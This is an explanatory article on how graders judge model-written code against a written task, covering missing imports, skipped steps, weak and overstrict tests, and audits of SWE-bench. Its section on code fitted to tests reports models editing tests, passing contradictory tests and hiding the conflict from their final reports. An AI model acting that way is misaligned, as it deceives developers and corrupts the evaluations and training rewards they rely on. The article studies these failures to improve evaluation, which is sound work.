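# Grading model-written code against a written task description: missing imports, wrong library calls and skipped steps

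## The written task, the code and the grader

Grading model-written code means deciding whether a language model's program does what a written task description requires. The model receives the description in ordinary language, sometimes with a function name or a few worked examples, and returns code. A grader then gives a verdict, usually pass or fail. Researchers use these verdicts to rank models on benchmarks. Developers also use them as the reward in training, so a mistaken verdict can affect the next model as well as the published score. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) found in *HARDTESTGEN* that models trained against more accurate tests wrote better code.

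The task description, or *specification*, is the natural-language text describing what the code must do. A *requirement* is a single demand in that text that can be checked separately. The *grader* is whatever judges the code: a test suite, a program that inspects the source code, another language model or a person.

Splitting a specification into requirements takes some judgment. The IEEE Computer Society's software engineering handbook, the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* (2024), states that each requirement should have only one interpretation, represent a single decision, and be testable, meaning someone can clearly demonstrate compliance or non-compliance. Even a very short specification can fail to meet these criteria.

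### A small task and a faulty program

Take a company that keeps its orders in a CSV file, a plain-text table. Each row has an order number, a customer's email address and an amount, and some orders appear more than once. A model receives this task:

> Write a function `summarise(path)`. Read the CSV file with pandas. Keep only the first row for each `order_id`. Replace each email with its SHA-256 hash. Return the total amount per email, largest first.

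Pandas is a Python library for working with tables. The SHA-256 function turns any text into a fixed-length string, so the output doesn't need to show the addresses. The specification contains five requirements of three kinds.

| Requirement | Kind |
|---|---|
| Read the file with pandas | on means |
| Keep only the first row for each `order_id` | on steps |
| Replace each email by its SHA-256 hash | on steps |
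| Return the total amount per email | on results |
| Put the largest total first | on results |

A requirement on results concerns only what comes out. Any program that returns the right totals in the right order meets it, however odd its insides. A requirement on means concerns how the program gets there. A program that read the file with Python's built-in `csv` module could return exactly the same totals and would still violate the specification. A requirement on steps names an operation that the program must carry out, and it sits awkwardly between the other two. Skipping the removal of duplicates changes the totals if the file has a repeated order with a non-zero amount, and changes nothing if no order repeats. (What it means for a program to have "performed" a step turns out to need a definition of its own.)

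Software engineers make a similar distinction. The *SWEBOK Guide* separates functional requirements from technology constraints, which name or forbid a particular technology. A requirement is functional if people would still have to state it when they had a computer with infinite speed, unlimited memory, no cost and no failures. Removing duplicates passes this test, so a required step counts as functional under the guide, while "with pandas" fails it. The guide also warns that a stated requirement is sometimes a solution somebody had in mind rather than the real problem. That may well be true of "with pandas", but a grader has to follow the text as written, since the company may have a good reason that it left out.

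The text also does not specify whether `Ann@example.com` and `ann@example.com` are one customer or two, or whether the function should return a pandas object, a dictionary or a list of pairs. A grader that accepts only one reading will fail code that follows another.

Here is the candidate program:

```python
import pandas as pd

def summarise(path):
    df = pd.read_csv(path)
    df["email"] = df["email"].apply(
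        lambda e: hashlib.sha256(e.encode()).hexdigest()
    )
    totals = df.groupby("email")["amount"].sum()
    return totals.sort_value(ascending=False)
```

It has three faults:

- It uses `hashlib`, the standard Python module that provides SHA-256, inside the lambda (a small unnamed function) and never imports it.
- It calls `sort_value`, a method that does not exist. The real one is `sort_values`.
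- It never removes the duplicate orders. One line, `df = df.drop_duplicates("order_id")`, would have done it.

### The same faults in the 2024 taxonomies

In 2024, several groups collected wrong programs written by the models of that time and sorted them by hand. Their categories already roughly separated missing imports, wrong library calls and skipped steps.

*Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) sorts 333 faulty Python functions into ten patterns. "Hallucinated Object", the use of something that neither exists nor is defined, made up 9.57% of the labels, and "Wrong Attribute", which would cover `sort_value`, made up 8.55%. "Incomplete Generation" covers only an empty function, a bare `pass` statement, or code that breaks off in the middle, so it excludes a finished program that skips one operation.

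Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) label that fault in *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*. They examined 557 wrong solutions by six models to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with tests, and distinguished import errors, undefined names, wrong methods, single missing steps and multiple missing steps. In their example of a single missing step, the program should count the distinct characters in a string regardless of case, but it doesn't convert the string to lower case first. They found that most programs with an undefined name crashed and failed every test, while programs that missed several steps often passed some of them.

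Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, classified 5,072 bugs into three types and twelve sub-types. They filed missing imports under syntax bugs and "API Misuse" (an API is the set of calls that a library offers) under runtime bugs. Calling a missing import a syntax bug is debatable, because Python parses the program without an error and fails only when it reaches the undefined name. Their counting rule matters more: they labelled each program by the root cause of its first error, and recorded a functional bug only where they found no syntax or runtime bug. `summarise` would therefore enter their statistics once, and its skipped step would not appear. Tambon and colleagues allowed several labels per program, so some of the difference between the published distributions comes from how each study counted bugs.

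*Uncovering Weaknesses in Neural Code Generation* (2024) likewise listed "missing pivotal semantics" separately from "wrong API usage", which included calls to non-existent functions. The percentages in all these studies come from models that are long out of date, but the categories remain relevant. *CangjieBench* (2026), which tests models on Cangjie, a programming language with little training data, derived its error classes from 788 failed GPT-5 programs, and one class still covered non-existent identifiers and incorrectly structured calls. That class accounted for 34.6% of failures when models worked from text, and 42.4% when they translated from Python and carried over Python-style names.

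### What a grader does

A grader can read the program without running it (a *static check*) or run it and observe what happens (a *dynamic check*). A static check might list every name the code uses and look for any that the code neither imports nor defines. It might also search the source for a required library. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation*, by Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley, describes similar rules in DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science tasks. These "surface-form constraints" require or forbid particular calls or keywords. The usual dynamic check is a test, which calls `summarise` on a prepared file and compares the returned totals with the expected ones.

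*Hidden tests* are grading tests that the model does not see while it writes the code. The practice comes from programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) explains that competitors see one or two example tests in the problem statement and submit code that is checked against others they cannot see. The test results must be hidden from the model too. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that once a model has revised its code in response to a pass or fail message, that test can no longer count as unseen validation.

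The *pass rate* is the share of programs that the grader passes. When the grader uses tests, a program normally has to pass all of them. Some studies instead average the share of tests that each program passes, which can give a very different figure. Ghosh Paul and colleagues list an early model, GPT-Neo, that passed 10.15% of the tests on the APPS benchmark on average but passed every test on only 1.12% of the tasks. The stricter count is the relevant one for a specification, since a program that meets four of its five requirements still violates it.

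### Two errors that can cancel

A grader can pass code that violates the specification, which is a *false acceptance*, or fail code that satisfies it, which is a *false rejection*. Every kind of grader, including a finite set of tests, can make both errors.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 800 of them comply with the task description. The grader wrongly fails 5% of the compliant programs and wrongly passes 20% of the others.

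| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Violates | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The pass rate is 80%, the same as the share of programs that comply, but 80 verdicts are wrong. The grader accepted 40 programs that do not comply and rejected 40 that do, so the errors cancel out in the pass rate and cannot be detected from it alone.

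The agreement is an accident of the numbers. Write *θ* for the share of programs that comply, *a* for the false acceptance rate and *r* for the false rejection rate. The expected pass rate *p* is then

*p* = *θ*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *θ*)*a*

and it equals *θ* only when *θ* = *a* / (*a* + *r*), here 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this for language models as graders, though the algebra holds for any pass-or-fail grader. Below the break-even point the pass rate is too high, and above it too low. If only 200 of the 1,000 programs complied, the same grader would pass 190 + 160 = 350. If 900 complied, it would pass 855 + 20 = 875. So the grader flatters a weak model and short-changes a strong one, and the true gap of 70 percentage points between them shrinks to 52.5.

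If *a* and *r* are known, and add up to less than one, the formula can be turned round:

*θ* = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*)

Someone has to estimate the two error rates from a sample of programs that people have labelled. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, with error rates of 30% and 10%, getting an interval narrower than ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited test data. The correction also assumes that the error rates carry over to the new programs, which is not a safe assumption for code. Wu and colleagues describe a re-evaluation of nine automatic checkers on 1,988 patches (changes to existing code) from a different repair tool, in which several kinds of checker did worse than before. Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. A developer about to use one of the programs would want to know which 80 verdicts were wrong, and the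 correction doesn't identify them.

### Two denominators

The 40 false acceptances in the table are 20% of the 200 bad programs and 5% of the 800 passing programs. The first percentage is the share of bad code that the grader passes. The second is the share of passing code that is bad, which also depends on how often the model writes bad code. If only 200 programs were compliant, the same grader would pass 350 programs, 160 of them bad, and the second percentage would rise from 5% to 46%.

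Studies measure the accuracy of tests with different denominators, sometimes under the same name. *AetherCode* (2025) treats a test suite as a classifier and measures the share of all incorrect solutions that it rejects (the "true negative rate") and the share of all correct solutions that it accepts (the "true positive rate"). *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) reports a true negative rate of 87.8% and a true positive rate of 91.4% for its tests, so about 12% of incorrect code passes and about 9% of correct code fails. He et al. use precision, the share of passing programs that are correct.

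The phrase "false positive rate" is often misread. In statistics it means the share of bad items that pass. *AlphaCode* gives "false positive rates" of 60% for APPS and 30% for HumanEval, but these are shares of passing code, because they come from inspecting solutions that had already passed. The 1.85% in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) is also a share of passing code, 4 of 216 patches.

On HumanEval, the share of passing programs that are actually wrong can vary widely with the model. *AlphaCode* reports 30%, while Wang and colleagues found 19 wrong programs among the 400-odd that passed, a little over 4%. Part of the gap may come from how strictly each group read the programs. But the *AlphaCode* figure comes from a small model that could make 200 attempts at each task, which gives bad code many chances to pass the tests, while Wang and colleagues took one solution per task from each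 of six models.

Recent results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from real software repositories, are also percentages of passing patches. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rejected 19.78% of previously passing patches with stronger tests. *SWE-Proof* (2026) overturned 26.8% by searching for inputs on which a passing patch and the human-written one behave differently. The chance that a bad patch passes is a separate figure and can be higher. In *SWE-ABS*, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If the stronger tests were always right and the original tests never failed a good patch, then 21% of that agent's passing patches were bad, but 44% of its bad patches had passed.

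Measuring both errors requires programs known to be good and programs known to be bad. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects both for each of its tasks and runs model-written test suites against them. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration wrote tests that failed on the original buggy program and passed on the human fix in 59.29% of tasks, but it accepted every sampled good patch and rejected every sampled bad one in only 9.21%. Neither of these last two conditions means much alone, since a grader that accepts every patch never rejects a good one.

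"Known to be good" is a judgment, and it can be wrong. *SWEPatchTest* takes its labels from the official tests of the benchmarks it draws on, so it inherits their errors. Wu and colleagues describe an older study in which new tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of the 16 had been mislabelled and the other six were false alarms.

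## Why code can pass its tests and still miss a requirement

Most published scores for model-written code come from tests, and there is a good argument for relying on them. Laid out premise by premise, it goes like this:

1. A test runs the program and observes what it does, so the verdict doesn't rest on anyone's opinion of the code.
2. Anyone can repeat the test and get the same verdict.
3. A test looks only at behaviour, so two programs that look nothing alike get the same verdict if they behave alike.
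4. The results that the tests expect are the ones the specification requires.
5. The inputs in the tests stand in for every input that the specification covers.

If all five hold, a program that passes the tests meets every requirement that concerns its behaviour.

One advantage of tests is that they ignore style. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct, 45 of which differed in syntax from the developers' own. A grader that compared the text of the code would have failed those 45. Repeatability is a little less certain, because it depends on the software around the tests. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found an ordinary bug in SWE-bench's log parser, the program that reads test results from the logs. It mishandled entries that ran over several lines. After fixing it, they found 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite (a 300-task subset) and 79 in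 SWE-bench Verified that the old parser had wrongly recorded as passing.

Expected results can also be wrong or stricter than the task description, which mostly causes good code to fail. The last premise is the one whose failure lets bad code pass. A CSV file can have any number of rows, so `summarise` has an unlimited number of possible inputs, and its test suite might cover ten of them.

### Separating inputs

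*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test as having a prefix, which sets up an input and calls the code, and an oracle, which checks whether the outcome is right. The oracle usually does this with an assertion, a statement that must be true of the output.

A test suite can be written as pairs (*x*₁, *A*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *A*ₙ), where *A*ᵢ is the assertion for input *x*ᵢ. A program *f* passes if *A*ᵢ(*f*(*x*ᵢ)) is true for every *i*. If a compliant program *g* passes and the suite rejects a faulty program *f*, then for some *i*, *A*ᵢ(*f*(*x*ᵢ)) is false and *A*ᵢ(*g*(*x*ᵢ)) is true, so the outputs *f*(*x*ᵢ) and *g*(*x*ᵢ) must differ.

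A test suite catches an omission only if it includes a *separating input*, one on which the compliant program and the faulty one behave observably differently, and an assertion that checks that difference. Adding other inputs won't change the verdict.

The running example shows both conditions at work. Add `import hashlib` to the faulty program and change `sort_value` to `sort_values`. It now runs, and its only remaining fault is that it never removes duplicate orders. Here is what it returns on two small files, with "ana" and "ben" standing for the hashed addresses:

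| Rows in the file | Compliant program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| (1, ana, 30), (2, ben, 50) | ben 50, ana 30 | ben 50, ana 30 |
| (1, ana, 30), (1, ana, 30), (2, ben, 50) | ben 50, ana 30 | ana 60, ben 50 |

The first file has no repeated order, so the faulty program passes any test that uses it. The second file is a separating input, but a test that uses it can still miss the fault. The faulty program would pass if the test checked only that the function returns two customers, that the totals are in descending order, or that Ben's total is 50. Checking Ana's total or which customer comes first would catch the fault. If Ben's order had been 70, checking who comes first would miss it, because Ben would be first in both the correct and the faulty output.

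An input that catches one faulty program may also miss a very similar one. Suppose the model had written `df.drop_duplicates()` without naming a column. That call removes a row only if it matches an earlier row in every column. In the second file the repeated rows are identical, so this program gives the right answer. A file in which order 1 appears first with an amount of 30 and then with 35 does separate it. Ana's total should be 30, and the program returns 65. A program that kept the last row of each order, and not the first, would return 35. (Some required steps leave no trace in the output at all, and for those no test of the output can work.)

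### Coverage

Developers often judge a test suite by its coverage. *Line coverage* is the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. *Branch coverage* is the share of possible decision outcomes that occur during the tests, so an `if` is fully covered only when its condition has been both true and false.

The repaired `summarise` contains no `if`, so testing it with a single-row file runs every line and gives 100% line and branch coverage. The model never wrote the line that should have removed the duplicates, so the coverage tool doesn't count it. Coverage can only reveal existing code that the tests didn't reach, so full coverage doesn't rule out a skipped step.

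Measuring coverage on the reference solution helps somewhat, but whether full coverage requires an input that exposes the missing step depends on how the reference is written. *Code2Bench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds tasks from functions in public repositories and keeps a task only if its tests, about 500 on average, reach 100% branch coverage of the original function. A reference version of `summarise` would contain the missing step, but the line `df = df.drop_duplicates("order_id")` runs on every file, whether or not it finds anything to drop. The single-row file would therefore still reach 100% coverage. If the reference instead used a loop that skips order numbers it has already seen, full branch coverage would require a test with a repeated order.

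A test can also run a line without checking everything the line did. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test can run every line of the function and confirm that the result is sorted without checking whether the original changed. A test derived from an implementation that sorts the list in place could even record the change to the original as expected behaviour.

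### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks a test suite by breaking a program on purpose. A tool makes one small change to the reference solution, such as turning `<` into `<=` or deleting a statement, and runs the tests on the result, called a *mutant*. A mutant that fails any test is "killed". If it passes every test, the suite can't detect that fault.

Deleting the `drop_duplicates` line from the reference version of `summarise` produces a mutant identical to our faulty program. The mutant passes a test suite whose files contain no repeated orders, and the maintainer can tell from that result which input is missing. This makes mutation testing much better suited to omissions than coverage is.

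Some mutants behave just like the original, though, and someone has to recognise them. For example, removing the duplicates after hashing the emails instead of before gives the same totals, so no test of the totals should kill that mutant. Deleting statements also works only for steps that the reference performs, so it can't cover a requirement that the reference's author forgot too.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) compared the two criteria directly in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* They cut a very large HumanEval test suite down to about 11 tests per task, once by keeping the tests needed for the same branch coverage and once by keeping those needed to kill the same mutants. GPT-4 passed 86.0% of tasks under the coverage-based suite, 82.9% under the mutant-based suite and 76.2% under the full suite, so both small suites missed faults, and the coverage-based one missed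 more. For several weaker models, the two small suites did about equally well, or the coverage-based one did slightly better.

A third small suite, with about 14 tests per task, did best, lowering GPT-4's score to 78.7%. Liu and colleagues built it from tests that had caught wrong programs by other models. At least on these tasks, models' actual mistakes were a better guide to useful tests than artificial mistakes.

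### Property-based testing

An ordinary test checks that one input produces one expected output. In property-based testing, the tester states something that should be true for every valid input, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to try to find one that violates it.

Adding a copy of an existing row to the end of the file shouldn't change the result of `summarise`. This property follows from the requirement to keep only the first row for each order. Testing it requires no reference solution or precomputed total, and the faulty program violates it whenever the copied row has a non-zero amount.

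Whether random testing finds the fault depends on the property chosen. Every compliant program also returns the totals in descending order, but so does the faulty one, so checking that property on a million random files would not expose the fault. A tester can also easily choose a property that is false, such as that the returned totals add up to the sum of the `amount` column. In the file with the repeated order, that column adds up to 110 and the correct totals add up to 80, so a test of this property would fail the compliant program and pass the faulty one.

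*Code2Bench* always tests whether the candidate gives the same output as the original function, but the generator still has to produce an input on which a faulty candidate's output would differ. Suppose it makes files of ten rows and draws each order number at random from a million possibilities. The chance that a file contains a repeat is then about 45 in a million, and even a set of 500 files would include one only about 2% of the time. If it draws the order numbers from 1 to 20 instead, about 93% of the files contain a repeat. Unless whoever sets up the generator thinks about duplicates, the tests will cover them only by luck.

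### EvalPlus and HumanEval

The reduced suites came from EvalPlus, which Liu and colleagues used in 2023 to show how much the original HumanEval tests had missed. HumanEval averaged 9.6 tests per task. For each task, ChatGPT read the reference solution and wrote about 30 new inputs. A program then made small random changes to these, such as adding one to a number or removing an item from a list, to produce many more. The researchers ran the reference solution to get the expected outputs. For 83 of the 164 tasks, they also wrote down conditions that a valid input must meet, so that code wouldn't fail on inputs that the task never covered.

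The new suite averaged 764 tests per task. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests (145 programs passed) to 76.2% on the new ones (125 passed). Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests scored above it on the new ones, so the weak tests had distorted the ranking as well as the scores.

One of the wrong programs was supposed to return the elements two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's version turned its list into a set just before returning it, which can lose the order. None of the original test inputs exposed this, but comparing the list [6, 8, 1] with itself did. Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's own reference solutions, including one that rejected 31 December as an invalid date. They had to rewrite the reference solutions before using them to produce the expected outputs.

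The models in that study are long obsolete, but later researchers applied the same approach to SWE-bench.

### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its grading tests from the pull request (the developers' proposed change) that resolved each issue. Some of these tests must go from failing to passing, and others must keep passing. The developers wrote them to check their own patch and had no reason to anticipate every way another patch might fall short.

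| Study | What it ran | Patches that had passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) | All the developers' tests | 877 | 68 failed (7.8%) |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu | Tests written to expose differences from the gold patch | 877 | 260 behaved differently (29.6%) |
| *UTBoost* | Model-written tests for 26 Verified tasks | 584 | 92 failed (about 16%) |
| *SWE-ABS* | Model-written tests, including tests against mutants | 11,041 | 2,184 failed (19.8%) |

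SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu first ran the repositories' other test files as well. That alone lowered the scores of the three agents they studied by 4.5 percentage points on average.

They then used a language model to write tests that would pass on the agent's patch and fail on the gold patch (the original human-written change), or the other way round. In one task, the SymPy mathematics library wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user created an ordinary point with automatic evaluation switched off. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error, and the official tests passed. The new test created a point with an imaginary coordinate, and the patched library accepted it.

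A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch isn't always wrong. The researchers inspected 77 such patches and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, partly because the issue descriptions were vague. If the sample is typical, about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since some of the undecided patches may also be wrong.

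*UTBoost* also compared each patch with the gold patch, using tests written by GPT-4o. One task required a curve-fitting function in the seaborn plotting library to handle missing data in its inputs *x* and *y*. An agent's patch passed the original test, in which both inputs had missing data at once, but stopped with an error when only *x* did. The 16% in the table covers only the 26 Verified tasks whose tests proved too weak, not the whole benchmark.

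The *SWE-ABS* result does cover the whole benchmark. Yu, Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to write tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for the issue and added more until they reached the lines that the gold patch affects. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches, called mutants, that passed the existing tests, and wrote new tests to reject them. For example, one task required the Django web framework to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The official test used a text password, so 25 patches passed without converting the password to text. They failed when a test used a number.

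An ablation, in which the researchers switched parts of the method off, supports the point about coverage:

| Tests used | Tasks where a passing patch now failed | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of new tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests for unreached lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests against mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Tests that reached more lines added 8 tasks, and tests against mutants added 53 more. The researchers didn't try the mutants without the coverage step, so the exact contribution of each is uncertain.

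Of 100 rejected patches checked by hand, 47 had wrong logic and 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Harder tasks didn't have better tests. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, where agents score far lower, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points.

The 19.8% figure may be too high, because the new tests for 53 tasks initially required details specific to the gold patch and the researchers had to correct them. With those tasks excluded, the tests still reject 1,683 of the 11,041 patches, or 15%, which seems a reasonable cautious figure for these agents. When Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the *UTBoost* tests on the same 11,041 patches, those tests rejected only 105. A patch that passes one set of strengthened tests may well fail the next, because each set checks only particular inputs.

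Stricter tests can also reject correct code. *SWEPatchTest* found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tests that rejected the most bad patches, 88.6% on average, but those tests accepted only 50.2% of the good ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the bad patches and accepting 76.5% of the good ones. Neither model's tests would be dependable for grading unless someone checked them against the task.

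### Code fitted to the tests

In the cases so far, the model simply left something out and the tests didn't catch it. The problem is worse when the model can see the tests, because it can then adjust its code to pass them.

This can happen without any intent to cheat. Wu and colleagues tested model-written patches against visible tests, which were also written by a model, and then against hidden tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the visible tests, but 50 of those failed the hidden ones. After the model revised its patches using the visible results, 251 passed the visible tests and 64 of those failed the hidden ones. The revision therefore added a net 22 patches that passed the visible tests, of which 8 also passed the hidden tests and 14 failed them. GPT-4o's results were similar, with a net gain of 9 patches that passed both sets of tests and 13 that passed only the visible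 ones.

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell whether a model has fitted its code to the tests, since a good program and a fitted one both pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making the tests contradict the written task. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and uses a model to alter the tests. One version makes a single expected value wrong, while the other adds a contradictory test alongside the original. For `summarise`, the altered test might use the file with the repeated order and expect "ana 60, ben 50".

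A program that follows the task description must fail a test altered to contradict it, so every pass implies a violation. The standard instructions told the model not to change the tests, and to stop and report any test that contradicted the task. Treating every pass as a violation is valid only if the altered tests are impossible to pass honestly. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the gold patch or with the original code unchanged. They had no reference solutions for LiveCodeBench and did not run this check there.

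GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with a contradictory pair, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value. Pass rates also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On LiveCodeBench tasks with a contradictory pair, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under loose instructions to 1% under the strictest, while the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. Letting GPT-5 stop and ask for a human cut its rate on the SWE-bench pairs from 54% to 9%.

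Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Hiding tests stops a model from fitting its code to them, but it doesn't add any test inputs. The faulty `summarise` would still pass a hidden suite that contains no repeated orders.

In autumn 2026, Ozer and Nti repeated the idea with newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They counted an episode as a violation if the agent edited the tests or if its code passed the contradictory one.

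| Model | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |

The researchers later added two models, one of which violated the specification in 69% of episodes and the other in all of them. The three models in the table that violated the specification clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of episodes, although they identified it in their reasoning in 95%. A developer who read only the final report would often not have known that anything was wrong.

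These rates depend on the instructions as well as the model. The instructions conflicted, and when Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test, there were no violations in 280 episodes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that an added instruction can also increase violations. GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule in 7% of cases when it worked alone on problems with one faulty test. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, it broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases (44%). Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case, even after seeing a teammate's violation accepted.

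Fitted code also distorts ordinary evaluations, where nobody has planted a contradiction. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it treated the cheating attempts. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that rates of confirmed violations on five agent benchmarks generally rose with successive model releases, then dropped with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The study didn't equalise the agents' access to the internet or to the repositories' history, so some of the change may come from the set-up rather than the models.

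## Why tests reject code that meets the requirements

Stronger tests catch more bad code, but they can also reject code that meets the requirements. Adding a test can only shrink the set of programs that pass, so it cannot fix a false rejection. To fix one, someone has to loosen or delete an assertion, or change the task description.

Suppose a model writes a correct version of `summarise` that returns its totals as a pandas Series, a labelled column of values. A test could still fail it in several ways:

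- The test enforces an implementation detail that the text leaves open. It might compare the result with a Python dictionary, or import a helper function called `hash_email`.
- The test checks a feature that the text never mentions. Its file might contain `Ann@example.com` and `ann@example.com`, with one customer as the expected result.
- The text points the wrong way. The description says "largest first", and the test expects the smallest total first.

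A program can satisfy an unstated detail by luck, but it can pass a test that contradicts the text only by disobeying the text.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls tests that enforce implementation details "narrow" and tests of unstated features "wide". OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* renames these faults "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The term "underspecified prompts" places the second fault in the task description, although changing either the description or the test would fix it.

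A test can check a detail that the specification leaves out and still be fair. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, use a thought experiment to define when tests are *overspecified*. Several competent developers who work in the repository read the specification, without seeing the tests or the original fix, and each writes a correct fix. The tests are overspecified if even one reasonable fix would fail. Contrived fixes don't count, nor do fixes that handle only the literal example in the text. Under this definition, a task can be overspecified even though nearly every model passes it, because those models may happen to make the choice that the tests require. The share of overspecified tasks is therefore not the same as the false rejection rate, which also depends on how often models choose differently.

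### Tests written to check one fix

SWE-bench's tests come from the pull request that resolved each issue, so a test can call any function that the developers' fix introduced and expect whatever value that function returns. This was harmless in the original project, where the tests only had to check that one change, but the model receives only the issue and the repository from before the fix.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` argument and asked whether they were missing something. The test requires the function to issue a deprecation warning with an exact wording, including the version in which the argument will be removed. The developers chose that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model can't see.

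An otherwise complete solution can fail because the tests use a single name that the task description never gives. In the task pylint-4551, a user wants pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams from Python code, to read type hints, so that a diagram shows `a : String`. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but the issue never mentions it. If a model puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint`, Python raises an import error while loading the test file, and none of its tests run.

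In the task sympy-18199, the tests instead check for fixes that the description doesn't mention. The task's pull request fixed three issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form *xⁿ* = *a* modulo *p*. The description comes from only one of them, the function's failure to return the solution *x* = 0 when *p* divides *a*, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

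The smaller examples below show how little it takes for a test to reject code that meets the requirements. Aggarwal and Hu describe the two Django tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the ones from vuls and webclients. The OpenLibrary task appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

| Task | In the text | In the test |
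|---|---|---|
| django-16667 | A date widget should not crash on a very large year | It must return exactly `"0-0-0"` |
| django-13794 | A template filter should join a string to a lazy string (one that Django evaluates only when needed) | Two lazy integers must also add up |
| vuls | Fall back to the name of the bundle directory | The name must lose its `.app` ending |
| webclients | The function takes an `Element` | The test passes a `Document` |
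| OpenLibrary | One space | Two spaces |

Tests written by a model can have the same fault. In *SR-Eval*, Zhan, Gao and colleagues (2025) observed that generated tests sometimes expect a particular natural-language message in an edge case that the requirement doesn't cover. They had another model compare each test with its requirement and either keep the test, send it back for revision, or call in a person if the requirement itself needed changing.

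### The audits of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be free of such tasks. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and how unfair the tests were, and OpenAI dropped the task if any of them gave a 2 or higher on either scale. At least one annotator thought the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1% of tasks, and at least one thought the description was underspecified in 38.3%. In total, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and took the 500 for Verified from the rest. It acknowledged that the rule was probably too strict.

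The later audit, published in February 2026, covered 138 of those 500 tasks, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
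| Tests check features missing from the text | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with. But if the engineers judged correctly, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed, even if the 362 that OpenAI didn't choose are all sound.

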